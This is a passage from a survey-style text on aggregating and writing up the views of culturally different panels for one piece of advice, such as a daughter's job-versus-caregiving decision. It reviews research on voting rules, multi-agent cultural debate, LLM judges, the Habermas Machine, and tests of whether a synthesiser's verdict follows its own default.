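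An and Du describe another approach, in which a developer first picks a voting rule, such as one that favours the reply that wins the most majority contests, and then designs the training formula to imitate it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the links between training methods and voting rules rest on preprints and are not yet settled practice. The survey also warns that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model won't reflect society's preferences. Changing the formula can't fix this, because it can't give weight to cultures whose members weren't asked.

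### Returning several statements

When no single reply represents the panels, the synthesiser can return a short list. A list of A and B would give every panel a reply it rates 5, whereas the best single reply averages 3.6. It is hard to decide which replies to include, and to find good ones that nobody has written yet.

Fish and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, treat this as electing a committee whose members are statements. They start from a standard called *justified representation*. If the list has *k* places, any group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the people and agrees on some statement must have at least one member who approves of something on the list. With two places and a 4 counting as approval, the list of A and B passes easily. Fish and colleagues add a stricter version, which matches each statement with an equal share of the people.

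In their method, a language model uses what each participant has written to predict how much that person would like a new statement. It also writes statements designed to please a particular set of participants. If it did both perfectly, the final list would be fair compared with every statement anyone could write, not only those under consideration. The follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), describes a list of five statements that the earlier work produced to represent the American public's views on personalised chatbots.

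The guarantee depends on accurate predictions, and language models predict some groups' answers better than others, so participants should rate the finished list themselves. A list can also be fair but unhelpful, for instance if three of its five statements have nearly the same meaning. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) therefore scores lists on redundancy and coverage as well as on representation, overall welfare and whether any one statement satisfies all the groups.

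The synthesiser can compare the best single reply with the best pair to decide whether the daughter needs a list. Here the pair raises the average rating from 3.6 to 5, so giving her only one reply would hide a real division among the panels. If every panel rated one reply 4 or 5, a second would mostly give her more to read.

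## Writing the synthesis in words

The rules in the last section give the same result to anyone who does the arithmetic correctly. Prose offers no such guarantee. Here are three true sentences about the original ratings, counting a 4 or a 5 as approval:

- Three of the five panels approve of taking the job.
- Three of the five panels approve of staying.
- No panel thinks it would be bad advice to delay.

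P3 belongs to both majorities, because it rates leaving 5 and staying 4. A writer who uses only the first sentence steers the daughter towards leaving, and one who uses only the second steers her towards staying. Neither has written anything false. Selecting the facts has the same effect as choosing an aggregation rule, except that the daughter can't see which rule it was. (All examples and calculations with the panels are again illustrations.)

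Using all three sentences doesn't remove the problem, because order and wording matter too. "Some panels put family first, but most would go" and "Most panels would go, but some put family first" report the same views, but many readers would take the second half of each as its conclusion. Writing that a panel "recognises" a duty suggests that the duty is real, while "feels" suggests only an emotion. Explaining that P4 "is under strong cultural pressure" makes P4's reason sound like an obstacle, and few writers would describe P1's view of careers that way.

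Still, prose can express things that ratings can't, such as that P5's judgement would change if the care were good. The synthesiser needs to keep this advantage without letting the writer's preferences determine the verdict unnoticed.

### Counting mentions in WorldView-Bench

One way to check a text is to count how often it refers to each culture. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers to 175 open questions that have no answer key, such as whether wealthy nations have a duty to help poorer ones and whether societies should preserve old festivals. OpenAI's o1 model generated the questions, another model checked them, and two human experts made the final decisions.

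The theory behind the benchmark comes from the sociologist Recep Senturk. He calls a worldview "uniplex" if it admits only one kind of knowledge, and "multiplex" if it makes room for several, including scientific, ethical and spiritual knowledge. Mushtaq and colleagues tried two ways of making a model's answers more multiplex. They first added an instruction that described the idea and asked for "both-and" thinking. They then built a system of several agents, each of them a copy of GPT-4o with its own instructions:

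1. A coordinator and a task agent divide the question into tasks for the different cultures.
2. Culture agents answer the tasks in character. The instructions for the Islamic agent, for example, tell it to stand for faith, morality and justice and to refer to the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as Al-Ghazali.
3. A "Multiplex" agent combines their answers into one text.

To score a text, GPT-4o goes through it and assigns each reference to one of eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and Others. The last class covers smaller cultures and also references that aren't cultural at all. If *R*ᵢ is the number of references to class *i*, its share is *p*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ / Σ*R*ⱼ. The score is the normalised entropy of these shares,

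*S* = −(Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *n*

where *n* is the number of classes. It is 0 if all the references belong to one class and 1 if every class gets the same number. A text that divides its references equally between two of the eight classes scores ln 2 / ln 8, or 0.33.

Eight models averaged 0.13 without any special instruction. Apart from "Others", Western references dominated, even for Fanar, a Qatari model built around Arabic. The added instruction raised the average to 0.26, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet highest at 0.56. The system of agents scored 0.94.

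The rise from 13 to 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the first figure is an average over eight models and the second is for GPT-4o alone. The software for the agents fully supported only OpenAI's models. GPT-4o had the third-highest score of the eight before any intervention, so it probably started above 13 per cent.

The formula also explains the 94 per cent figure. A text that refers equally to the seven named cultures and never to "Others" scores ln 7 / ln 8, or 0.94. Mushtaq and colleagues report shares of about 14 per cent per culture, which matches an equal split of one seventh (14.3 per cent) each. They told the agents to speak for particular cultures, and the score shows that the final text mentioned those cultures about equally often.

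A text that refers twice to each of the five panels gets a perfect entropy score of 1, whether it tells the daughter to go or to stay. A more careful writer might refer once each to P1, P2 and P3 but three times each to P4 and P5, because the recommendation goes against those two and they deserve an explanation. That text scores only 0.91, so explaining a disagreement at length lowers the score.

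Mushtaq and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the tone towards each culture. For the system of agents, the tone was 67.7 per cent positive, which they count as a further success. They suspect that a neutral tone can mean the model treats a culture as unimportant. That may sometimes be true, but a text can easily praise a perspective it decides against. For example, it can admire P4's devotion to parents for several sentences and then ignore P4's advice.

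A low score is more informative than a high one. If a text on family duty refers only to Western ideas, readers can't learn other cultures' views from it. Someone should still read a low-scoring text, because practical advice that names no culture also gets a low score. Mushtaq and colleagues list other limits, including the English-only questions and the reliance on GPT-4o as evaluator. In the system of agents, GPT-4o also wrote the texts in which it found the references and judged the tone.

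### Multi-Agent Cultural Debate

Another approach is to have the culture agents talk to each other before anyone writes the summary. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, gave a model five detailed personas. (This is a different Tan from the one who tested personas in Singapore.)

| Persona | Description |
|---|---|
| Western | A 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam |
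| East Asian | A 22-year-old computer science student from Guangzhou |
| African | A 30-year-old community health worker in Nairobi |
| Middle Eastern | A 32-year-old woman who runs a catering business in Amman |
| South Asian | A 27-year-old engineer who lives with his parents in Chennai |

Each persona comes with a list of values. The student from Guangzhou, for example, is given social harmony, collective well-being, filial piety and saving face. The agents therefore start from a textbook summary of a region, and one planner from Amsterdam represents people across both Europe and the United States.

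In the first round, each agent answers the question according to its culture. In the second, it reads the other answers and revises its own. A summary model then merges the five revised answers. To do this, it has to choose what counts as common ground and which differences to keep, and both choices give some agents' answers more weight than others. Tan and colleagues, however, say that this model only formats the outcome and doesn't judge or weigh anything.

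Tan and colleagues call their strategy "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences", but they instruct the agents only to seek common ground, not to defend differences. Each agent must align with the others' examples and look for a general answer, "trying to find common ground and maximize overall agreement". It must end by summarising the actions and examples it shares with other cultures, without analysing what those actions mean.

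One of the paper's examples shows this effect. Asked what people usually eat for breakfast, GPT-4o answered eggs, toast or cereal, and a judge labelled this Western. After the debate, the answer was "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm drink. The new answer covers more of the world but names no specific foods. Another answer was less vague and included mansaf, a Jordanian dish, and ugali, which is common in Kenya.

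In the daughter's case, a list of common practices might include that families everywhere care about their elders and talk things over, which all five panels could accept. Since the agents may not discuss what an action means, P4's belief that the daughter owes her mother her presence could easily disappear in the second round, before the summary model starts.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and traditions. Model judges labelled each answer as biased towards a particular culture or as having "no bias", a label they could also give to an answer that covered several cultures. For GPT-4o's answers in English, the average share of "no bias" labels rose from 47.6 to 57.6 per cent. Two other models improved by 14 and 9 points. An ordinary debate between agents without cultural personas lowered GPT-4o's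 figure to 39.5 per cent, so debate alone wasn't responsible for the gain.

Asking questions in Chinese mostly replaced GPT-4o's Western default with an East Asian one. When it answered the Chinese questions directly, judges found less Western bias but much more East Asian bias, which one judge saw in 38 per cent of the answers.

### Judges who can't agree on what is neutral

The figures behind the average of 57.6 per cent vary very widely. The next table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's English answers that each judge considered free of cultural bias. Within each column, all the judges read the same answers.

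| Judge | Direct answers | After the debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 88 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 94 | +34 |
| Qwen-32b | 51 | 77 | +26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 | 54 | +13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 21 | −9 |
| Mistral Large | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 70b | 10 | 11 | +1 |

GLM4 rated almost none of the direct answers as biased, while Llama rated nine out of ten as biased. A company could truthfully report either figure. After the debate, four of the judges rated the answers clearly better, three rated them practically the same, and DeepSeek-R1 rated them worse. The gain was largest when GPT-4o judged text it had written.

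Tan and colleagues recognise that a single judge is unreliable and propose a vote among judges with different cultural personas. With this vote, GPT-4o's "no bias" rate rose from 69 to 86 per cent. But all the voters run on GPT-4o. The table shows disagreement between *models*, and a vote among personas of one model hides that disagreement without resolving it.

The counting rule also favours a finding of no bias. The label with the most votes wins, and in a tie the lowest-numbered label wins, where 0 means no bias, 1 means Western and 2 means East Asian. If two of five judges find no bias, two find Western bias and one finds East Asian bias, the official result is "no bias", even though three of the five think the answer is biased. The same can happen without a tie if two judges find no bias and the other three each name a different region. Tan and colleagues describe the tie-break as conservative,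 which would be fair if a false accusation of bias were the main danger, but here the rule counts doubtful cases in favour of the method under test. It would be better to ask the judges first whether the answer is biased, and to ask about the region only if a majority says yes.

They also tested which parts of the method matter, with Qwen-32b as the only judge. The full version has five agents, two rounds and the instruction to seek common ground.

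| Version | "No bias" (%) |
|---|---|
| Full version | 80 |
| Without cultural personas | 59 |
| Without the instruction to seek common ground | 61 |
| One agent | 60 |
| Three agents | 70 |
| One round | 53 |
| Three rounds | 64 |

With one round, the summary model merges five separate cultural answers, and the judge finds bias in almost half the results. Most of the improvement comes in the second round, when the agents are told to converge. This fits the breakfast example. If the judge mainly rewards answers that avoid particulars, telling the agents to be general will raise the score whether or not the answer treats the cultures more fairly.

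Tan and colleagues suggest that a third round smooths the text too much and loses cultural nuance. That is an odd explanation for a lower score, since a text with fewer cultural details should look less biased to the judge. They didn't repeat the runs because of the cost, so chance may account for part of the drop. With 100 questions, a result near 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Two rounds may be best, but the evidence comes from one run, scored by one judge, on questions about customs such as breakfast.

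Tan and colleagues counted different content words per 100 characters to show that the answers hadn't become empty. The debated answers scored 8.65 and the direct ones 8.11. This measure doesn't distinguish specific wording like "toast" from general wording like "staple carbohydrate", and it tends to favour short texts, which have less room for repetition.

The two systems reward nearly opposite ways of writing. The answer about a staple carbohydrate names no culture, so WorldView-Bench would count any references in it as "Others" and score it 0. The same answer seems ideal for a judge checking for bias. Anyone scoring a written synthesis therefore has to decide first whether a balanced text should mention everyone or no one. The daughter needs to know who disagrees and why, so a text that avoids particulars would serve her worse.

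### How a discussion creates its own weights

Debate between agents looks fair because each one gets a turn. The agents may nevertheless differ in how readily they give way, and this decides where they end up. Suppose one agent rates a reply 2 and another rates it 4. In each round, the first moves a tenth of the way towards the other's rating, and the second moves four tenths. They approach an agreement at 2.4, not 3. The stubborn agent has four times the influence of the flexible one, although no rule says so. In general, if the two move by fractions *a* and *b* of the gap, they converge on

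(*b* × first rating + *a* × second rating) / (*a* + *b*)

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, found something similar when model judges conferred. They gave one judge strict instructions and the other lenient ones. The judges scored a text from 1 to 5, then revised their scores four times after reading each other's scores and reasons. The combined score was the average of their final scores. The texts were 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries of news articles, all scored by human raters, and six models took turns as the judges.

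The table shows the average score on each set of texts and the typical error compared with the human scores. (The error is the root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily.)

| Judges | Essays: average | Essays: error | Summaries: average | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| One judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
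| Two neutral judges who confer | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| A strict and a lenient judge who confer | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| The same pair, with scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 3.67 | 0.99 |

The strict and lenient judges together were less accurate than one judge working alone. Song and colleagues also tested each role separately and found that the consensus was well to the strict side of the midpoint between the two. Further rounds generally made the essay scores worse. The roles seem to be the main cause of the lower accuracy, since two neutral judges who conferred did almost as well as a single judge.

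Anchoring, the pull of a number someone has already seen, could also have explained the harsh scores. Song and colleagues tested this by removing the scores from the messages and leaving only the reasons. The judges then disagreed more and their results got worse, so anchoring doesn't explain the harshness. Giving the two roles to different models didn't reliably help either, and no mixed pair beat the best single judge.

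The wording of the roles may explain part of this. The strict judge had to assume that an essay was flawed until there was clear evidence of quality, while the lenient judge had to lower any score it couldn't support with evidence. Pointing to a spelling mistake is easier than proving that an essay is interesting, so the lenient judge may have had more reason to lower its scores.

The study looked at strictness rather than culture, and neither essays nor news summaries involve a conflict of values, so we can't use it to predict how five cultural personas would settle the daughter's case. It does show that agreement among agents is poor evidence of balance. If a developer describes P4 as a firm believer in duty and P1 as an open-minded professional, P4 may win the discussion because of those adjectives. The developer could check by swapping the adjectives and running the debate again.

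### Selecting a text or blending several

A synthesiser with several drafts can choose one of them or blend them all. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) compared these approaches on 42 tasks in coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics, reasoning, science and summarisation. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every task. Then either a panel of three other models chose the best answer, the three writers voted, or Claude Sonnet blended the answers into one text. The judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus.

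| Procedure | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel selects one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The writers vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| One model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

A win rate of 0.5 means the result was as good as the single answer. Blended texts usually lost, and selection beat blending on all 42 tasks.

The first column exaggerates the difference because the same judges selected the winning answers and scored them. Maryanskyy and colleagues repeated the scoring with three models that took no part in the selection. One of these scored 99.6 per cent of its comparisons as ties, so the second column uses the other two. Selection's lead over blending falls by more than half, from 0.631 to 0.299, but the order stays the same.

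They explain the result with a simple model. Let *M* be the average quality of the drafts, *O* the quality of the best one, and *s* the skill of whoever selects, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality is then

*Q* = *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*

If three drafts score 3, 6 and 9 points, a perfect selector gets 9 and a random one averages 6. A selector with a skill of one half averages 7.5. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that blending has a skill of about zero, so it yields at best the average, and less if the parts don't fit together. In this model, collecting varied drafts helps only if somebody can recognise a good one.

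None of the tasks asked for a judgement across cultures, although a few concerned matters such as organ allocation. Claude Sonnet blended the texts in a single step, and its blends were compared with text from Claude Opus, usually the more capable model. A better writer with time to revise might produce better blends.

The formula also assumes that each draft has a single level of quality and that everyone would benefit from the best one, which isn't always true in cultural synthesis. If the drafts are P1's advice and P4's advice, selecting one leaves the other panel with nothing. Selection makes more sense when each draft synthesises all five panels' views. The synthesiser could write ten such drafts, or ask ten people to write one each, and let the panels choose. A draft written as a whole is also more likely to have a consistent line of reasoning than a paragraph with one clause from each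 panel.

### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an early system along these lines, which they described in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who made public discussion central to his theory of democracy. It helps a small group to write a joint statement on a political question:

1. Each member writes down an opinion.
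2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule for rankings, the Schulze method, combines the predictions and picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system writes and ranks a new set in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants in Britain. Group members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together after the discussion. Tessler and colleagues found that the successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. They obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of Britain.

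The system has a big advantage over the cultural debate because its weights are open to inspection. The drafting model may favour some opinions, but the system chooses among the drafts by a stated rule, and a critic could try another rule and see whether a different draft wins. The members also read the result and can object to it. There is some evidence that members notice when a text leaves them out. In work on an earlier system, presented in 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues secretly based a statement on the opinions of only part of the group, and the excluded members were more likely to disagree with it.

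The 56 per cent figure is a modest win, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so it is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced facilitator. The system also does not check facts. If P5 is wrong about the care home, the statement may incorporate the mistake instead of correcting it.

The British sample is the more serious limit for cultural synthesis. People who disagree about taxes or immigration in one country still share a language, a legal system and many of the same newspapers. The predicting model would have to work equally well for all five panels, because a panel whose endorsement it predicts badly would lose influence at the ranking stage, even though the voting rule treats everyone alike. The panels can avoid this by ranking the final drafts themselves, which takes longer but is practical with five drafts instead of five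 thousand.

Like other rules that reward broad approval, ranking drafts by predicted endorsement can favour platitudes, so the drafting instructions should require each draft to recommend something.

### Working rules for the writer

The most useful precaution is to settle the verdict before anybody writes the text. The synthesiser chooses a rule, applies it to the panels' ratings and records the result. The writer then explains a decision already made. If the text seems to favour another reply, an editor can see that it departs from the record. If the inputs are opinions without ratings, the synthesiser can still state a rule in advance, such as recommending only what every panel has confirmed it can accept.

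Every claim about what people think needs to name who thinks it. "Many cultures value family" could refer to two panels or five, and to a mild preference or a conviction. "Panels 4 and 5 rate staying 5" is less elegant but much harder to misread. However, readers may take "panel 4 believes" to mean "everyone in that country believes". When a panel was divided, the writer can reduce this risk by reporting the split, such as 13 members out of 16.

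Dissent belongs next to the recommendation, with the dissenters' own reasons. Writers often put it in a closing sentence about respecting different traditions, where it can't affect the judgement. P4 and P5 need separate sentences, because merging their reasons into "concerns about the mother's welfare" would misreport P4 and hide the one fact that could change P5's position.

Here is a text for the daughter that follows these rules, assuming the synthesiser had settled on the lowest-rating rule:

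> The five panels disagreed about your decision. We had agreed in advance to recommend the reply whose lowest rating was highest, so we suggest that you delay and decide with your family. Every panel rated this between 3 and 4 out of 5. Panels 1, 2 and 3 preferred that you take the job and arrange professional care, which also had the highest average rating. Panel 4 thinks you should stay however good the care is, because a daughter owes her mother her presence. Panel 5 also thinks you should stay, but only because it doubts that the care would be good. If you can settle that doubt, four of the five panels would approve of your taking the job.

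This text mentions each panel, though not equally often, and some judges would call it biased because it contains specific beliefs about family. It would probably do worse on both kinds of score than a smooth paragraph about finding balance. But the daughter can see that a particular rule led to the choice to delay, and that inspecting the care home is a sensible next step.

Before the daughter sees the draft, the writer should show it to the panels and ask whether it states their views and reasons correctly. Asking whether they like it would restart the vote. If P3 replies, for instance, that it also approved of staying and the draft omits this, the writer can add it. If a panel wants a different recommendation, the writer must refuse unless the panel shows that the synthesiser applied the rule wrongly.

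As a second check, someone who hasn't seen the ratings reads the draft and tries to write down which reply each panel preferred and how strongly. If they can do this for P1 but not for P4, the draft is missing something about P4, even if it mentions P4 as often as P1.

When there is room for only one sentence, as in a notification or a search result, the synthesiser can still give the recommendation, the reason and the disagreement: "The panels split between leaving and staying, and we suggest delay because none of them objects to it." Nobody will complain about a sentence that gives only the common ground, such as "all cultures value both family and personal growth", but it is much less useful and hardly shorter.

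## Testing whether the verdict follows the synthesiser's default

A synthesiser can name every panel, give every dissenter's reasons and still defend a verdict reached before reading any of them. To detect this, evaluators have to change what the synthesiser reads and see whether the verdict changes too, because reading the text more carefully won't reveal it.

The simplest measure comes from rearranging the earlier formula for a verdict *V* that mixes the panels' average rating *r* with the synthesiser's default *d*. The weight on the default is

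*k* = (*V* − *r*) / (*d* − *r*)

Suppose the synthesiser rated reply B, which tells the daughter to stay, at 2.0 before it saw any perspectives. The five panels' average is 3.2, and the written verdict gives 2.6. The weight on the default is then (2.6 − 3.2)/(2.0 − 3.2) = 0.5, so the default counted for as much as all five panels together. (The calculations with the panels are still illustrations.)

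### A test in five steps

1. Record the default. Ask the synthesiser to rate each reply without showing it any perspectives, in several wordings and, for a language model, in several languages.
2. Remove one panel and ask for a new verdict. Then put the panel back with its ratings reversed, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2.
3. Swap the culture labels of two panels, but leave their ratings and reasons where they are. Then take the labels away altogether.
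4. Change the order in which the panels appear.
5. Give the same material to a synthesiser of a different origin.

A language model needs a new conversation for each version. People can't forget what they have read, so committee members should write down their own ratings before opening the file, and different people should judge the altered versions.

The next table shows what should happen to the verdict on reply B if the synthesiser weights the panels equally.

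| Version | Panels' average | Verdict if *k* = 0 | Verdict if *k* = 0.5 | Verdict if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| P4 removed | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.0 |
| P4 reversed | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Labels of P1 and P4 swapped | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Order changed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| New synthesiser with a default of 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

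Removing P4 lowers the average from 3.2 to 2.75, so if the verdict does not change, it did not depend on P4. If it also does not change when the tester removes each of the other panels in turn, the synthesiser probably did not use any of them.

If the verdict changes when only the culture labels change, it depends on the synthesiser's ideas about those cultures as well as on what the panels said. This is a fault if the cultures are supposed to have equal weight. It may be legitimate if the synthesiser announced weights based on population or stake, because it needs the labels to apply them.

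If the verdict changes with the order of the panels, some panels have more influence because of their position. Five rotations put each of the five panels in every position once, and averaging the five verdicts removes most of the effect of order.

Replacing the synthesiser moves the verdict by *k* times the difference between the two synthesisers' defaults, which here is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. If their defaults are the same, the verdict won't move, even if both synthesisers ignore the panels.

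Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version several times. If single verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the tester averages ten runs of each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.13. With *k* at 0.5, removing P4 shifts the verdict by only 0.23, which could easily be chance. Reversing P4 shifts it by 0.4, about three standard errors. Reversal is therefore the better test, but it takes more work because someone also has to rewrite P4's reasons to fit its new ratings.

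Reversal also shows how much weight each panel has. When P4's rating of reply B falls by four points, the verdict falls by 0.4, so P4's weight is 0.1. If the tester does this for all five panels and the weights add up to 0.5, the other half of the verdict came from something other than the panels. This second estimate of *k* doesn't require knowing the default.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the synthesiser takes an average. An honest synthesiser that used the product rule would rate reply B at the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5. The formula would then give the default a weight of 0.57, even though it had not affected the rating. The tester can avoid this error by calculating *r* with the rule the synthesiser announced.

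Favouring some panels can produce the same rating as a default. A synthesiser that gave P1 and P2 a combined weight of 56 per cent, and split the rest equally, would also rate reply B at 2.6. Reply A can distinguish the two explanations, because a default of 2.0 with a weight of one half would lower its rating from 3.6 to 2.8, while favouring P1 and P2 would raise it to about 4.0.

The formula cannot estimate *k* when the default equals the average. If the synthesiser's default for reply B were 3.2, the verdict would be 3.2 whatever the weight, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The estimate is also unreliable when the default is close to the average. With a default of 3.0, a change of 0.1 in the verdict would change the estimate of *k* by 0.5. The test therefore works best on replies for which the synthesiser's default is far from the panels' average.

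The default may vary. If different wordings give defaults between 1.6 and 2.4, *k* could be anything from 0.38 to 0.75, and the tester should report that range.

### What the default depends on

A model's average answer across many named cultures can't safely be treated as its default, so the first step is still needed. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested 13 models in simulated conversations, some set in one of 12 countries and others with no country given. A model judge scored how strongly each model showed behaviours such as political bias, from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 for political bias when no country was given, but averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. The conversations also changed with the country, so the label alone did not produce the gap. Even so, the average across countries would have been a bad estimate of what the model does when nobody mentions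 a culture.

Explicitly mentioning a culture in a prompt usually affects a model's output more than changing the prompt's language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Telling a model to answer from a country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of people there than using the country's language did. Doing both was no better than giving the instruction in English. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a similar study of image generators, mentioning China in an English prompt raised the images' score for power distance by 0.31 on average, while switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that GPT and DeepSeek each shifted significantly on two of Hofstede's value dimensions between English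 and Chinese prompts, but most comparisons showed no clear difference.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the daughter's case. One of its ten dilemmas concerns an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents who need support. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice to users from ten countries, and two model judges scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The prompts varied the language and the country separately. Advice in Spanish averaged 4.05, and adding "I am from Mexico" lowered this to 3.52. In Portuguese, naming Brazil raised the average from 4.10 to 4.27.

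With the country named in every prompt, switching from English to the user's language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. Ten dilemmas are too few to establish such small effects, but the results suggest that no single correction for language would suit every model.

Because labels have such a strong effect, the tester should record a second default by giving the synthesiser the names of the five cultures without their ratings or reasons. If the final verdict is closer to this second default than to the panels' ratings, the synthesiser relied on its prior assumptions about the cultures.

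### The claim of a Western default

Many researchers say that language models express Western values by default. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five models' answers with national surveys and concluded that the answers favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It used only English prompts and cautioned against applying results from survey questions to other uses.

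In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2025) tested the claim by having models choose between pieces of advice. They collected 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other parts of life. For each one, OpenAI's o3 wrote ten one-sentence answers, one to fit each GLOBE cluster, and a human annotator checked them. The answers didn't name their cultures, and Rahman and Salam rotated their order. Seventeen models then each chose one answer to every dilemma and gave a reason.

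| Cluster | Average share of choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2 |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5 |
| Anglo | 11.3 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6 |

Random choice would give each cluster 10 per cent. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1 per cent of the time for Cohere's command-r to 30.6 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. On family dilemmas, the models chose it 23.9 per cent of the time on average.

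The Nordic, Germanic and Anglo answers together received about 44 per cent of the choices, against 30 per cent expected by chance. Nordic answers accounted for nearly three quarters of the excess, so "Western" is too broad a description of this result. The Anglo answers did no better than the Sub-Saharan African ones, although English-language text is the usual explanation for a Western default.

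The results also depend on how o3 portrayed each culture. If it wrote more sensible advice from the Nordic profile than from the Eastern European one, models might choose the Nordic advice for its quality. People from the ten clusters did not write the answers or choose between them, so there is no human figure for comparison. All the prompts were in English.

The experiment also supports changing the order of the panels. Rahman and Salam call the overall effect of position negligible. But when models chose the Eastern European answer, it was listed first 15.5 per cent of the time and eighth 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 10 per cent for each position. A culture that a synthesiser seldom favours may depend more on its position in the list.

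In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, which is rich and democratic but not Western. Jeripity Venkata reports that the three models' advice was more individualist than local values by 0.76 points on average, but in Japan it was more collectivist than local values by 0.43 points.

These gaps are less reliable than that study's comparisons between prompts. They compare advice with survey answers on related subjects such as divorce and obedience. The paper's table also gives several countries scores of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which under its stated method would require everyone surveyed in each of those countries to give the same extreme answer. For India's view of women's careers, the text gives 2.08 and the table gives 1.00.

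The lean also changes with the subject. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked gpt-4o-mini, an older model, whether various acts could ever be justified. They asked in the languages of countries where people had answered the same questions in surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. But it condemned tax cheating and bribery more harshly than people in most countries do, and was generally more lenient about political violence. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors a model produced with and without a named culture. When no culture was named, its metaphors for time, death and freedom were closer to its American ones than to those of some other cultures, but its metaphors for family were not.

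Model judges can err in opposite directions for different cultures. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared model judges' scores for AI-generated stories with those of local raters in five African communities. The model judges scored the Xichangana stories between 60 and 69, while the local raters gave an average of 24.5, though that average is uncertain because the raters agreed poorly with one another. For Kikuyu stories, two of the model judges scored 14 to 16 points lower than the local raters. Lowering every non-Western score to correct for generosity would make the Kikuyu error worse.

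On survey questions and personal advice, models' unprompted answers tend to resemble those of rich democracies, many of them Western. This tendency doesn't predict how a particular model will rate reply B, and the results on family are mixed, so the tester should measure the default on the actual replies instead of assuming its direction.

### Replacing the synthesiser

If models simply reflected the culture of their developers, a Chinese model would be a good replacement for an American one. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models prioritise values such as autonomy, while Chinese models prioritise values such as harmony.

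Several other comparisons gave different results. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's survey to six models and added up the differences between each model's scores and a country's on six dimensions. They counted a total of 90 or less as strong alignment. Asked in English with no country named, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was 68.5 from the United States, closer than GPT-5 at 76.75. GPT-4, an American model, was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75). GPT-4.1 was 89.25 from China when the questions were in Chinese.

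These figures show only which of two countries a model is closer to. Luther and Brown also asked models what the average person feels, not what they would answer themselves, so part of the result may reflect whom the model takes to be average. Still, the developer's country clearly did not determine which country a model was closer to. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, a Chinese model. Rahman and Salam found that models from the same developer made similar choices, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen fell into different groups.

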